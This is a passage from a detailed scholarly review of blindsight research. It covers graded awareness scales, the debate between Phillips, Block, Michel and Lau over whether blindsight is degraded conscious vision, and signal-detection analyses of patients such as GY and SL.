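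### SL and three other patients

A later experiment supplied the missing level-0 contrast trials. In *Reliability in reporting perceptual experience*, published online in 2018, Mazzi, Tagliabue and colleagues tested SL again with three other patients, AM, FB and LF. Each patient had 990 trials with small grey discs, lighter or darker than the background, including 10 percent catch trials. The researchers set the discs' brightness for each patient after measuring that patient's detection thresholds. The analysis of brain activity for SL, now 49, included 139 trials that she answered correctly and rated 0.

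As a group, the patients were at chance at levels 0 and 1, and above chance at levels 2 and 3. They hardly ever reported an experience on catch trials, and SL did so on only 4 percent, compared with 30 percent in the earlier contrast session. The patients had several hundred level-0 trials in total, so an accuracy of 57 percent would very likely have been detected. This is better evidence than SL's original results that performance can depend on reported awareness, because the patients could do the task only when they reported a fairly clear experience.

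It is less clear that the result applies to blindsight. Only SL had lost V1 completely on one side, while AM and LF had lost part of it. Mazzi and colleagues report one accuracy test per level for the whole group, which could hide some unconscious discrimination in a single patient. They also did not ask a binary question in this experiment, so it is unknown whether AM, FB and LF would have seemed to have blindsight with the older method, and therefore whether the graded scale corrected a mistaken diagnosis in their cases.

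The patients also differed in how they used the scale. FB never chose level 1. She gave most of her ratings at level 2, "almost clear", which seems to have been her label for the faintest experience she had. The other three used level 1 most often. In the earlier experiment, SL judged contrast correctly on 65.5 percent of her level-1 trials, but in the new one the group performed at chance at that level. A "brief glimpse" therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of visual information, and level 2 for one patient may be equivalent to level 1 for another.

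Scalp recordings of electrical activity give some independent support for the ratings. Mazzi and colleagues looked for the visual awareness negativity, a dip in voltage about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus that is larger when healthy people report being aware of it. In AM, LF and SL, the dip grew as the ratings rose, on the side of the head opposite the stimulus. FB blinked too often for usable recordings. The ratings were therefore related to early visual processing, but this does not settle what the patients experienced. A stronger unconscious signal could also produce a larger dip and make a patient more willing to choose a higher rating. A later wave, which some researchers link to access and decision-making, did not differ significantly across the three levels, though with three patients a real difference could easily go undetected.

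### A scale that separates feeling from seeing

Garric, Sebaa and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociation between objective and subjective perceptual experiences*, added a level for non-visual feelings, which the PAS lacks. *The nature of blindsight*, which three of them later wrote with Derrien, explains that they based their Sensation Awareness Scale (SAS) on how patients describe their blind field in clinics and rehabilitation. Patients constantly talk of "feeling" or "sensing" things there, and may not want to report this in an experiment if the only options refer to seeing.

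| SAS level | What the patient reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | Saw nothing |
| 2 | Probably saw nothing, but is unsure |
| 3 | Felt something |
| 4 | Saw something |
| 5 | Saw something clearly and can identify it |

Garric and colleagues tested seventeen people who had lost vision on one side of the visual field. They based their main results on the eight whose loss was complete on perimetry, to be sure that the stimuli fell in a blind area. On each trial, an X, an O or nothing appeared. In the detection task, the patients said whether something had been presented. In the identification task, they had to say "X" or "O" even when no letter had appeared. They gave an SAS rating after each trial in both tasks.

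The researchers then measured how well the ratings separated letters from blanks. Their measure, which they call subjective sensitivity, is the area under the ROC curve. It is 0.5 if a patient gives the same ratings to letters and blanks.

Only one patient, P2, met their criteria for blindsight, and it was type 1. Three patients had no residual ability. The other four, P1, P3, P6 and P7, gave higher ratings when a letter had appeared, although they could not identify it. Garric and colleagues named this new dissociation "blindsense". Kiefer and Kammer describe it in their review as the reverse of blindsight, because the patients are aware of a stimulus but perform at chance.

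In his commentary on the study, Phillips finds the result unsurprising because people can often detect two things without being able to tell them apart. For example, two colours made from different mixtures of wavelengths can both be vivid and look identical. The evidence for blindsense compares awareness of one thing, the presence of a letter, with performance on another, its identity. SL had shown the same pattern three years earlier with stripes, colours and moving bars. Twenty years before the study, Zeki and ffytche had named GY's awareness of unidentified motion "gnosanopsia".

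Blindsense would be more surprising if the patients were unable to detect the letters that their ratings tracked. Kiefer and Kammer note that three of the four were at chance in the detection task. Phillips checked the raw data for two of them. P7 had said "nothing" on every trial and P6 on every trial but one, which was a hit, so neither gave any false alarms.

The usual formula cannot give a meaningful d′ for such answers, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers normally correct the counts slightly to avoid this, but if a patient never says "yes", the corrected value is near zero whatever the patient's true sensitivity. The subject from the opening section, with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 3.5, says "yes" to only about 2 stimuli in 100. Shown 40 letters, that subject would say "nothing" to all of them about 40 percent of the time. P6 and P7 could have been in the same position, or,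 as a reviewer of Phillips's commentary suggested, they may have given up on the task. When they could give intermediate answers on the SAS, their reports did distinguish letters from blanks. GR and SL showed a similar pattern, but here the binary question was about whether anything had appeared, so a change from asking about a feature to asking about the stimulus cannot explain the result. Phillips's explanation does not extend to the remaining patient who was at chance in detection, evidently P3.

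P1 detected letters above chance, but in the identification task he was right significantly less often than someone guessing. He did well in his sighted field, so he had not mixed up the response keys. Garric and colleagues called this "reverse blindsight". A patient who cannot tell an X from an O scores around 50 percent, so P1's reliably lower score means that he had information about the letters but attached the wrong names to them. Phillips suggests that the two letters looked different to P1 but not like an ordinary X and O, and that he guessed the wrong way round. Feedback after each answer would test this, since P1 should then learn to swap his answers. Phillips also points out that P1 does not strictly have blindsense, which requires chance-level identification.

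### What the SAS ratings measure

Phillips objects that the SAS is not really a scale. Someone who felt something but is certain they saw nothing would want to choose levels 1 and 3 but reject level 2, and someone who saw the letter clearly might have felt nothing. Level 3 therefore has no fixed place between 2 and 4, yet the ROC calculation depends on the order of the levels.

This objection is weaker against blindsense than against the diagnosis of P2. If a patient uses every level equally often for letters and blanks, the area under the curve is 0.5 whatever the order of the levels, so a wrong order cannot create a difference. It can hide one, though. If a patient chose level 3 after every letter, and after blanks chose level 2 half the time and level 4 the other half, the ratings would separate letters from blanks perfectly, but the area would still be 0.5. A wrong order therefore might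 explain P2's failure to reach significance, but it cannot explain the four positive results.

Phillips also argues that "subjective sensitivity" actually measures detection, since it scores the ratings by whether a letter was present. He is right, so the measure is useful for checking that ratings respond to the stimulus. But it cannot show that the experience was non-visual, which is what Garric and colleagues claim. The area under the curve combines all five rating levels, so a patient can score high by reporting that they saw something. P1 reported seeing something on 20 percent of the trials with a letter. To show that blindsense is a feeling without sight, a patient would have to choose level 3 more often for letters than for blanks while levels 4 and 5 stayed equally rare for both.

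Scattered light could also produce blindsense, since a patient might well describe a blurred glow as sensing something on the blind side. Phillips notes that Garric and colleagues report no control for scattered light, such as a test in the natural blind spot.

In a 2020 reply to Phillips, Garric, Caetta, Sergent and Chokron agreed that binary questions draw very conservative answers from patients and mask conscious experience. They continued to defend the extra level because it fits what patients say about themselves and makes them more willing to report what they perceive. So neither side takes a binary "no" as proof that a patient experienced nothing, but they disagree about whether the experience behind the higher ratings is poor vision or another kind of sensation. In *The nature of blindsight*, three of the same researchers and Derrien still describe blindsense as a debated concept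 that needs experimental confirmation.

### One case of blindsight in eight, or none

P2 could tell X from O in her blind field, although her detection was at chance and her SAS ratings did not differ significantly between letters and blanks. Phillips denies that she had type 1 blindsight. On more than half of the trials with a letter, she chose level 2 or 3, which he counts as reporting some awareness. She chose level 2 on 40 percent of her correct trials but only 17 percent of her incorrect ones. Her identification score barely reached significance and her subjective sensitivity narrowly missed it, so the gap between them was small.

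Phillips's reading depends heavily on level 2. A patient who chooses it doesn't *think* she saw anything, so it is closer to a hesitant denial than to a report of awareness. She may have felt unsure because she had some experience, or because she was making a decision using information she could not experience. Phillips also leaves level 3 out of the comparison of 40 with 17 percent because its place in the order is unclear, but he made that choice after seeing the data. P2's results are too borderline to be a clear case of either unconscious vision or degraded conscious vision.

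Garric and colleagues conclude that blindsight is uncommon after a stroke, and on Phillips's reading none of the eight patients had type 1 blindsight. But telling an X from an O is demanding, and SL's abilities varied from one visual feature to the next. Some of the three patients who showed no residual ability might have done better with a moving bar or with light and dark discs.

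## The argument that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, 2020

Phillips's doubts about P2 fit a general account of blindsight that he published in *Psychological Review* the same year. He claims that blindsight is "severely and qualitatively degraded but nonetheless conscious vision", and that patients do not acknowledge it because their criteria are conservative. The claim covers people who deliberately pick an answer about a stimulus in the blind field, but not indirect effects of the stimulus on behaviour. It also excludes reflexes, so it would still stand if a patient's pupil responded to light without any experience. Phillips leaves monkeys aside.

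Phillips argues that blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision, not just ordinary sight at lower contrast. Losing V1 kills cells as far back as the retina, and GY's brain rewired itself after his accident, so Phillips sees no reason to expect vision to weaken evenly. Some abilities might survive intact while others disappear. Phillips can therefore accept the strange pattern of losses that Kentridge described, but his hypothesis is also harder to refute, because almost any pattern of performance could count as some kind of degraded vision.

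### The exchange with Block

Phillips first made the argument about neglect, a condition in which people with brain damage, usually on the right side, fail to respond to things on their left. The philosopher Ned Block had cited two studies of such patients as dramatic evidence of unconscious seeing. In one, by Vuilleumier and Landis, three patients marked the middle of a figure that creates the illusion of a rectangle, and they placed the mark as if they had registered the shapes at both ends. But when they judged whether two such figures were the same, they noticed only 4 of 24 differences on the left.

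The same three patients were right on all 24 identical pairs. In *Consciousness and Criterion* (2016), Phillips points out that a bias towards answering "same" would produce this pattern, and that healthy people show such a bias when things are hard to tell apart. The patients might have seen the left side poorly and called the figures the same whenever they were unsure.

This argument takes up an old problem in research on subliminal perception, which is where to draw the line between conscious and unconscious perception. A person has an objective threshold, above which they can tell stimuli apart, and a subjective threshold, above which they will say that they saw something. Psychologists such as Eriksen and Holender tied consciousness to the objective threshold, which rules out unconscious discrimination from the start. Phillips needs only the weaker claim that the subjective threshold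 is the wrong place to draw the line. If an experimenter pays a subject $1 for each correct "yes" and charges $100 for each false one, a subject who wants to make money should say "yes" only when more than 99 percent sure. The subject will then deny seeing many stimuli, but hardly anyone would conclude that the money had made those stimuli unconscious.

Phillips also thought Block was in a poor position to rely on patients' denials of seeing. Block holds that people can experience more than they can report or use in reasoning, and he had suggested that some patients with a condition related to neglect experience the things they say they cannot see. If so, Block needs a reason to take other patients' denials at face value.

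Block (2016) conceded in *The Anna Karenina Principle and Skepticism about Unconscious Perception* that he had never considered neglect and blindsight among the best cases of unconscious perception, because brain damage may disturb the processes behind a patient's reports. He preferred experiments on healthy people, such as those using continuous flash suppression, in which one eye is shown a colourful pattern that changes ten times a second while the other is shown a face or a house. Subjects can go for seconds or even minutes without noticing the face or house. At its best, the method leaves them at chance when they guess what the picture was, and their confidence does not predict whether they are right.

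In another method, one eye is shown a red face on green and the other a green face on red. The colours fuse, so the subject sees a plain yellow square. When subjects had to guess whether the hidden picture was a face or a house, they were right 52.7 percent of the time, barely above chance. But brain areas that respond to faces and houses were still active.

Block cited a review that lists 24 such methods, and argued that it was unlikely that every one had its own fatal flaw. He called Phillips's criticisms an ad hoc list. In their published debate, Phillips and Block discussed several experiments in detail. Block conceded that studies measuring how quickly a hidden picture reaches awareness had used inadequate controls, though he thought the flaw probably did not affect the study he had cited. They never agreed on whether the remaining effects belong to the person or only to some part of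 the visual system, which *Does perceiving require perceptual experience?* treats as a turning point in the dispute.

Even if Block is right, his examples cannot replace blindsight. His subjects are at or near chance when they try to say what the hidden picture was. The evidence that they processed it comes from brain scans or from small effects on attention and speed. GY, by contrast, could name the correct interval almost every time. The claim that people can deliberately use visual information they never experienced therefore still depends heavily on blindsight.

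### Denying a line and naming its orientation

Phillips's model of that ability, adapted from the psychologist Neil Macmillan, plots the response of the horizontal channel from the opening section on one axis and the response of the vertical channel on the other. Each trial is a point. Trials without a line scatter around the origin. A horizontal line shifts the cloud of points along the first axis, and a vertical line shifts it along the second.

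The subject says there was a line if the point lies far enough from the origin, and judges its orientation by which side of the diagonal the point is on. The diagonal also runs through the region where the subject says "no line", so a point there is still evidence for one orientation over the other.

With the earlier figures, a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 3.5, the subject still names the orientation correctly on about 85 percent of the lines they deny seeing. Phillips only has to move the first boundary outwards to make ordinary near-threshold vision look like blindsight. He also claims that the signal is conscious even when it falls short of that boundary. This does not follow from the geometry, so he has to argue for it separately.

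### Matched performance and different appearances

Weiskrantz thought he had a decisive objection to any account of blindsight as degraded vision. An experimenter can choose stimuli so that a patient performs equally well in the blind and intact fields but still reports awareness only in the intact one. Weiskrantz argued that since performance is the same, the difference must lie in awareness.

Phillips answers that people can succeed at the same task by different means. A colour-blind driver knows from the position of a traffic light that it means stop, while someone who cannot recognise shapes may know it from the colour, so they give the same answer despite having different experiences. If things similarly look different in a patient's two visual fields, the patient may apply a strict criterion for "seeing" in one and a relaxed one in the other.

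Lau and Passingham showed healthy people a square or a diamond, followed by a mask after either 33 or 104 milliseconds. Subjects identified the shape equally well at both delays but reported seeing it less often at one of them, which Lau and Passingham called "relative blindsight". Jannati and Di Lollo later pointed out that the shape and the mask fuse into one object at 33 milliseconds and look like two at 104. A subject can work out the shape from the fused object but may be reluctant to say that they saw the target. Phillips acknowledges a claim by Peters and colleagues that relative blindsight also occurs with stimuli whose appearance is better matched. His argument shows that matched performance with different reports does not by itself prove a difference in consciousness. Whether it also explains GY's case depends on how things look in GY's blind field, if they look like anything.

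The next objection is that GY's sensitivity to static targets was higher in the two-interval task than his yes/no answers predicted. Phillips adopts Azzopardi and Cowey's explanation that GY's criterion was unstable, so he must explain why it was unstable.

### Naming the place where the target was not

Persaud and Cowey tried to avoid awareness reports. A patch of stripes appeared in the upper or lower quarter of one side of GY's visual field, and he had to name the quarter where it had *not* appeared. Higher contrast improved his performance in the intact field but worsened it in the blind field. At high contrast in the blind field, he named the patch's actual location 62 percent of the time, almost as often as when he was told to name it (64 percent). They concluded that he could not have been conscious of the information, or he would have used it to avoid naming the patch's location.

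Phillips suggests that GY picked the stronger side as usual unless he saw the patch, in which case he picked the other side. If his standard for seeing was very strict, he would hardly ever have switched. This fits the numbers, since seeing the patch on only about 2 trials in 100 would have been enough to lower his score from 64 to 62.

But GY could have reduced his errors to 36 percent with a simpler rule, by comparing the two quarters and naming the weaker one. If he had a faint experience of something in the upper quarter, it is odd that he answered "upper" when asked where nothing had been. Phillips replies that the unconscious reading has the same problem. GY was making slow, voluntary choices, and information that can guide such a choice towards a patch should also be able to guide it away, whether or not he experiences the patch. So both readings have trouble explaining the result,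 and Persaud and Cowey's confidence in the experiment was misplaced.

### Acting without a prompt

Blindsight patients rarely act on things in the blind field unless an experimenter asks them to. The psychologist Anthony Marcel wrote that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Many researchers take this passivity as a sign that the vision is unconscious.

Phillips finds the example fanciful, since no blindsight patient can recognise a glass. More seriously, he argues that acting on a signal, like reporting one, requires the signal to pass a criterion. Someone who doubts that there is anything on their right will not reach for it. Most patients also have an intact half of the visual field, which serves them much better. The patient TN, who had lost V1 on both sides and so had no intact half to rely on, walked down a cluttered corridor without help, although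 his case is controversial. Petra Stoerig found that her patients could detect stimuli without a cue. People with normal vision also ignore much of what they experience, such as the hum of a fan.

Some philosophers give the objection a different form. *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* notes that patients withhold belief about the blind field and seem rational in doing so. It argues that this would be a mistake if their visual information were good evidence, so the information gives them no justification, because it isn't conscious. Phillips thinks that information a person can use to make a deliberate choice does give them a reason, even if they would never offer it as one. A patient who has a very faint experience and doubts that it means anything could also rationally withhold belief, so the patients' caution is weak evidence about whether they experience anything.

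### GY's bets

In a study by Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, GY detected stimuli correctly 70 percent of the time but placed the best bet on only 48 percent of his decisions, so he often seemed not to know when he was right. Phillips points out that a high bet was always the best choice under the rules. Someone with no insight into their own answers would have scored perfectly by betting high every time, so the score measured GY's willingness to take risks as much as his awareness. In a later study, GY's bets did seem to track whether his answers in the blind field were right, though less well than in the intact field.

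This is a good answer to those two experiments. Phillips also says that even a proven lack of insight would not count directly against him, because information can fade or pick up noise between the answer and the bet. That may be true, but it also means that bets that do track accuracy cannot give him much support. He treats brain scans in a similar way. GY showed weak activity in the left prefrontal cortex, but researchers disagree about whether that area produces experience or only judgements about it.

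### One signal or two

After answering the objections, Phillips argues that his view should be the default. Everyone already accepts that people have conscious perceptual signals and variable criteria. The usual view of blindsight adds a separate unconscious signal, which he thinks is justified only if the data require it. He sees the same pattern in other conditions, such as amnesia, where models with a single memory system fit the behaviour of people who seem to remember things unconsciously. He can therefore offer a reply, at least for brain damage, to Block's complaint that his criticisms have no unity. The philosophers Berger and Mylopoulos have criticised this kind of scepticism about unconscious perception, and Phillips replied that a model with only conscious perception should be the starting point.

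The appeal to simplicity is weaker than it sounds, because a defender of unconscious vision also needs only one signal. Peters, Ro and Lau distinguish the response criterion, which governs what a person says, from a perceptual criterion inside the visual system, which governs what the person experiences. They propose that the signals in blindsight fall below the perceptual criterion, so the patient does not experience them but can still use them in a forced choice. Phillips objects that this requires two kinds of criterion. He also argues that changing the wording of a question is more likely to affect what patients say than what they see. This second point is stronger, and it applies well to the perimetry experiment in which GY's blind field shrank when the instruction changed from "see" to "aware", but it does not apply to stimuli that GY denied under every instruction.

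### What patients should report if Phillips is right

Phillips predicts that if patients have experiences they do not acknowledge, they should acknowledge them when the instructions, the available answers or their motivation change. He also predicts that if one conscious signal guides all their choices, their reports of awareness should rise and fall with accuracy as long as their criterion for reporting awareness does not change.

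For the first, Phillips cites the two perimetry maps, GR's and SL's ratings, and GY's remark that he was "seeing a lot". Barbur and colleagues had also found in 1993 that GY reported seeing movement, and they declined to call his vision blindsight. Two less famous patients, GN and FB, are better evidence. According to ffytche and Zeki, both had completely lost the relevant part of V1, yet they almost always said with confidence that they saw the stimuli, and they could draw what they saw. GN found little difference between a blurred disc in his blind field and one in his intact field. From ffytche and Zeki's data, Phillips roughly estimates a d′ of 1.8 and a criterion of 0.3 for GN. With those values, GN would say "yes" to about 73 of 100 stimuli and 12 of 100 blanks, which is close to how a healthy person might respond to a faint target.

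For the second prediction, he cites a study by Morland and colleagues of seven people blind in half of the visual field, including GY. Only the three who reported awareness could discriminate the moving stimuli. Zeki and ffytche's blocks of trials mostly fit the prediction too.

These results count against the view that losing V1 always abolishes visual experience. They count much less against the view that the loss abolishes experience for some stimuli and weakens it for others. On that view, patients would also sometimes report awareness, and their reports would tend to follow their accuracy because stronger signals would more often reach the perceptual criterion. The results match Phillips's predictions, but a rival account with a single signal and a perceptual criterion would have made the same predictions.

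### What it might be like

To explain the denials, Phillips has to say what patients experience. He relies most on work by Alexander and Cowey, who asked GY and another patient, MS, to locate a stimulus in one of four parts of the visual field. MS did well with a square and with stripes that had sharp edges but fell to chance when the edges were blurred. GY could still locate the blurred versions, but in a detection task he fell to chance with blurred red and green patches that appeared gradually.

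GY could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, but he lost this ability when Alexander and Cowey uncovered the patch slowly. He also told red from blue on 92 percent of trials, but on only 48 percent when he kept his eyes shut until the patch had appeared. He seems to have relied on how strongly a sudden change caught his attention, rather than on colour vision. Alexander and Cowey concluded that both patients could detect only "events" that stood out to a greater or lesser degree.

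On this account, a patient might experience a place as different from its surroundings without experiencing any particular colour, brightness or shape there. This fits GY's description quite well. He told an interviewer that he sometimes noticed movement in the blind field, but it had "no shape, no color, no depth, no form, no contrast". The account fits DB less well, since such an experience cannot easily explain everything he could do. Phillips suspects that DB is no longer a pure case, because later reports describe afterimages and some recovery of sight.

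Healthy people give descriptions similar to GY's when they see a stimulus poorly. Subjects in masking experiments have described a masked word as more like a mental image than a word on a screen, much as GY said that he had imagined flicker without seeing it. When two discs flash in quick succession, observers can see something dark flapping between them that does not look like an object, which is close to the black shadow on a black background that GY described. These people were certainly conscious of the stimuli, so an odd or negative description does not show that GY lacked conscious vision.

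The likeness is suggestive, but it only helps the argument for stimuli that GY did describe. The 2020 argument is also in some tension with Phillips's 2016 debate with Block, where he used Alexander and Cowey's results to argue that blindsight may not be perception at all, because detecting edges and sudden changes does not amount to representing objects in the world. In 2020 he counts the same abilities as conscious vision. He can hold both positions if a person can have a visual experience that represents no object, but then "vision" means much less than it usually does.

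### Why patients would deny it

GY's criterion looks less strange next to those of healthy people. In a masking experiment by Anders Sand, subjects were usually conservative, and those with the lowest sensitivity were the most conservative. Phillips suggests that they were trying to keep false alarms rare. Signal detection theory shows why this would produce the pattern. The midpoint from which c is measured lies d′/2 above the mean of the noise. To give a false alarm on only 1 percent of blanks, a subject must place the criterion 2.33 standard deviations above that mean, so

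c = 2.33 − d′/2.

For a person who allows himself one false alarm in a hundred, c is 0.83 if his d′ is 3 and 1.83 if it is 1. Azzopardi and Cowey measured a c of 1.87 for GY, so if his d′ was about 1, he was behaving like a careful person who cannot see well and allows himself that false-alarm rate. Such a person would say "yes" to about 9 stimuli in 100.

Phillips adds several reasons for caution. An experience without objects, shapes or colours may not seem to count as "seeing". GY may sometimes have felt that something had happened somewhere and assumed that it was on his good side. Patients also regard the blind side as useless and the tests as tedious, so they may get into the habit of saying "no".

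GY also had personal reasons not to say that he saw things badly. He had thought of himself as blind on the right since he was eight. Laboratories around the world flew him in, he read the papers about himself, and he appeared in documentaries, because he was supposed to do something remarkable without awareness. Scientists he knew had built theories on this ability. Phillips does not accuse him of dishonesty. The argument is plausible, but it also works against Phillips, because a patient who is sensitive to what experimenters expect may report faint glimpses to one who hopes to hear about them.

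### Why the criterion would drift for static targets

Phillips builds on a theory of how people set criteria, which Azzopardi and Cowey had already applied to GY. In this theory, every trial leaves a fading trace. Some traces pull the criterion back towards the average of recent signals. Others lower it after a "yes", because something that was there a moment ago is probably still there. When there are few traces, each new trial moves the criterion a lot. People can also draw on traces from earlier experience. This may be why they judge whether a line is vertical, which they have done all their lives, more consistently than whether it is tilted by 13 degrees.

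GY ignored his blind side in everyday life, so he had no store of everyday experience to keep his criterion stable in the laboratory. Phillips thinks GY may not have ignored moving things, which would explain why he had trouble only with static targets, but he admits that this is speculative. He suggests testing the explanation by giving healthy people random feedback, which might make their criterion unstable too, though he estimates that this could take about 35 hours. Without such a result, the explanation fits the facts mainly because Phillips designed it to fit them.

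### A bet that a high criterion cannot bias

Brogaard and Gatzia defend the unconscious reading against these arguments. Besides their argument from ordinary two-interval tasks, which measure only ability, they discuss a design by Peters and Lau in which the two-interval question is about awareness itself.

Peters and Lau showed healthy people two masked intervals, one with a tilted patch of stripes and one with nothing. The subjects said which way the patch tilted in each interval, then bet on the answer they trusted more. Someone who discriminates without awareness should get the tilt right more than half the time but bet on the interval with the real patch only half the time, since a correct answer would feel no different from a guess about a blank. A conservative criterion could not produce this pattern, because subjects compare the two intervals and don't have to say they saw anything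 in either. Peters and Lau found that the gap between accuracy and betting was no larger than an ideal observer would show.

Brogaard and Gatzia are right that we can't draw conclusions about blindsight from this result. If a patient like GY identified the tilt well and still bet at random, Phillips could no longer appeal to a reluctance to say "yes". He would have to claim that the experience had faded, or become too noisy, by the time of the bet, which would be much less convincing because the same information had just guided a correct answer.

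### Three claims of different strength

Phillips conflates three claims that need different amounts of evidence. The most modest is that a patient's denial does not prove the absence of experience. The graded-scale studies support this well, since SL, P6 and P7 all responded on the longer scales to kinds of stimuli they had not acknowledged in their binary answers. Garric and colleagues also accept this claim.

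There is also fairly good evidence for the further claim that some patients have some experience in the blind field, especially SL's glimpses of the striped patches, which she almost never reported on blank trials. A critic can still say that she had a hunch or a non-visual feeling, but that is less plausible at the higher levels of the scale, where SL and GR were usually right about what they had been shown.

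Phillips's conclusion that blindsight reveals no gap between performance and awareness holds only if experience explains the discrimination in every case. The graded scales do not establish this. Once SL used the scale, contrast was the only feature she could still discriminate, and the later experiment with four patients tested only contrast. GY also gave blocks of accurate answers without reporting awareness, which Phillips can only explain by suggesting that GY was bored or trying to please.

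Phillips takes SL's chance performance when she reported no experience (level 0) as support for his view. His graph does not predict this result, because a subject relying on a single signal can perform well above chance at level 0, as the earlier example with two channels showed. The result therefore gives the degraded-vision hypothesis no special support, and good performance at level 0 would refute the hypothesis only if it were better than a single signal would allow.

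## The reply from matched performance, 2021 onward

Michel and Lau's comment directly follows Phillips's article in the 2021 volume of *Psychological Review*. They accept that patients are aware of some stimuli in the blind field, especially fast ones with high contrast. They base their argument on the stimuli GY seemed least aware of, which were faint, colourless, and static or slow. They say that blindsight is rare, so a theory of it has to explain the exceptional cases. This is fair, because Phillips claims that no patient deliberately picks the right answer without any experience to base it on, and one well-documented exception would refute that claim.

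### Aware of what?

Michel and Lau ask whether GY's experience in his blind field, if he has any, explains his success. He cannot judge whether a line was horizontal or vertical from a vague sense that something happened. His experience has to represent the line's orientation, or at least give him a clue to it. Phillips had suggested that awareness in blindsight might be "feature-agnostic", meaning that a patient is aware of something but not of its particular features. Michel and Lau reply that such awareness cannot explain how the patient tells those features apart.

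Michel and Lau's first example is SL. On the graded scale, she performed at chance on four of the five features, yet reported some awareness on more than half of those trials. They conclude that her reports often had nothing to do with the feature she was judging. This weakens SL's results as support for Phillips, but it doesn't support unconscious vision, because she no longer had any above-chance performance to explain on those four features. DB is a better example for them, since he sometimes performed better under conditions that removed all the experience he acknowledged, though he may still have had fainter experience that he didn't acknowledge.

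An experience can also help someone identify a feature without representing that feature. DB told red from green by how strongly he felt that something was there. This method fails when both stimuli produce equally strong feelings, as the same bar moving up or down probably would. Good performance on such pairs is therefore harder to explain by a vague feeling than good performance with colours.

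Michel and Lau also draw on a less famous result from Stoerig and Barth's matching experiments. GY had accepted a faint moving texture in his intact field as a match for a moving bar in his blind field. With static stimuli, Stoerig and Barth found no match. As soon as GY could see anything in the intact field, he called it "visual" and "no match at all" for what he was aware of in the blind field. Phillips can explain this, because he thinks experience in the blind field differs in kind from normal sight. But the successful match used moving stimuli, so it is not evidence that GY visually experiences the static stimuli on which Michel and Lau rely.

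### Bets instead of reports

The next argument relies on GY's bets in Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, which used betting to measure awareness without asking about it. According to Scientific American, GY could stake £1 or 50p on each guess about whether a symbol had appeared in his blind field. He bet high on only 48 percent of his correct answers. The researchers found that people also missed winnings in a gambling task and an artificial grammar task, and concluded that people in all three tasks were unaware that their decisions were correct.

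Persaud (2009) explains in *Post-decision wagering* that the method assumes people will bet high when they are aware that they have decided correctly. But knowing that an answer is right is different from seeing the stimulus. *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* raises this objection.

People also differ in how much they mind losing. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, asked thirteen people to judge whether a briefly shown, masked string of letters was a word, then bet on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, and the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. As the high bet grew, people chose it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at telling words from non-words. On Persaud's measure, raising the stakes alone would seem to have made them less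 aware of the letters.

Fleming and Dolan estimated that their subjects weighed a loss about 2.7 times as heavily as an equal gain. Leaving aside the other terms in their model, someone who weighs losses this way should bet high only when more than 73 percent sure of being right, since 2.7/(2.7 + 1) is 0.73. GY was right 70 percent of the time. If he weighed losses the same way and had no idea which of his answers were correct, he should never have bet high. If he had some idea, he should have bet high on the answers he trusted most, which might well include about half of the correct ones. So the 48 percent figure does not show that he lacked insight. Judging his insight also requires knowing how often he bet high after a wrong answer and how he bet on equally hard stimuli that he could see.

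### 43 percent and 3 percent

Persaud, Davidson and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*, made that comparison in GY's two visual fields. A display of horizontal and vertical bars appeared on the left or the right, and he said whether the horizontal ones were on top. The bars had low contrast in his intact field and high contrast in his blind field, so that the task was equally hard in both. He was right about 75 percent of the time in each field, according to Discover magazine.

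| | Intact field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of the bars | low | high |
| Correct answers | about 75% | about 75% |
| Trials with reported awareness | 43% | 3% |
| High bets | equally often | equally often |
| How well bets separated right answers from wrong | better | less well |

Michel and Lau's first argument also makes this task a good choice. Both arrangements contain the same bars, so a general feeling that something was there would not tell GY whether the horizontal or vertical bars were on top. He might be able to tell if horizontal bars felt stronger than vertical ones and he noticed whether the stronger feeling came from above or below.

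Michel and Lau rule out several ordinary explanations for GY's denials of awareness. He gave all the answers in the same experiment, so tiredness, caution or a general dislike of the word "aware" should have affected both fields. He bet high as often in the blind field as in the intact one, so he wasn't more afraid of losing there. If he had wanted to keep false alarms rare, as Phillips suggests healthy people do, he should have used the same criterion in both fields, because his sensitivity was equal.

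A difference in criterion alone can explain the reports only if it is quite large. Suppose the signal behind GY's awareness reports is equally strong in both fields, relative to the noise. He would report awareness on 43 percent of trials if his criterion were 0.18 standard deviations above the average response to the bars, and on 3 percent if it were 1.88 above. The criteria for the two fields would therefore have to be about 1.7 standard deviations apart.

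Michel and Lau doubt that one person would hold two criteria so far apart. They cite a study by Gorea and Sagi, in which people with normal vision were not very flexible in applying different criteria at different places, and another in which people were slow to adjust a criterion. Phillips replies, as he did to Weiskrantz, that things may look different in the two fields. GY might also have set a stricter criterion on the right because he believed he was blind there. Michel and Lau object that this belief should also have affected his bets. But the belief need not have made him bet less, because after decades of experiments GY could believe both that he was blind on the right and that his guesses there were usually correct.

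GY may not need two criteria. Suppose that in the intact field the bars produce a signal with a d′ of 0.95, the value at which the two-channel model gives 75 percent correct, and that his criterion is 1.13 standard deviations above the mean of the noise. He then reports awareness on 43 percent of trials. Suppose also that the damage to V1 shrinks all activity on the blind side, including noise, to 40 percent of its normal size. If the experimenters raise the contrast until he is equally accurate again, his d′ returns to 0.95. But the unchanged criterion is now 2.83 of the smaller standard deviations above the mean of the noise, and he reports awareness on 3 percent of trials. A single fixed criterion can produce both figures, and it fits Gorea and Sagi's finding better than two criteria do. The calculation does not show whether responses below that criterion are felt.

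Catch trials would hardly help here. In this example, GY would report awareness on 13% of blank trials in the intact field but on only about 0.2% in the blind field. An experimenter would need thousands of blank trials to measure the blind-field rate well. A more practical test would be to give GY a graded scale in both fields and see whether his lower ratings separate bars from blanks equally well in each.

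### What the bets add

A difference in criterion does not explain why GY's bets tracked his accuracy less well in the blind field. A person might be right on 75 percent of trials, bet high on half of them, and base the bets on exactly the same evidence as the answers. That person should be right on about 87 percent of the high bets and 63 percent of the low ones. Someone with no insight into their own accuracy would be right on 75 percent of both. These figures stay the same when signal and noise shrink together, so something else must have weakened the link between GY's answers and his bets.

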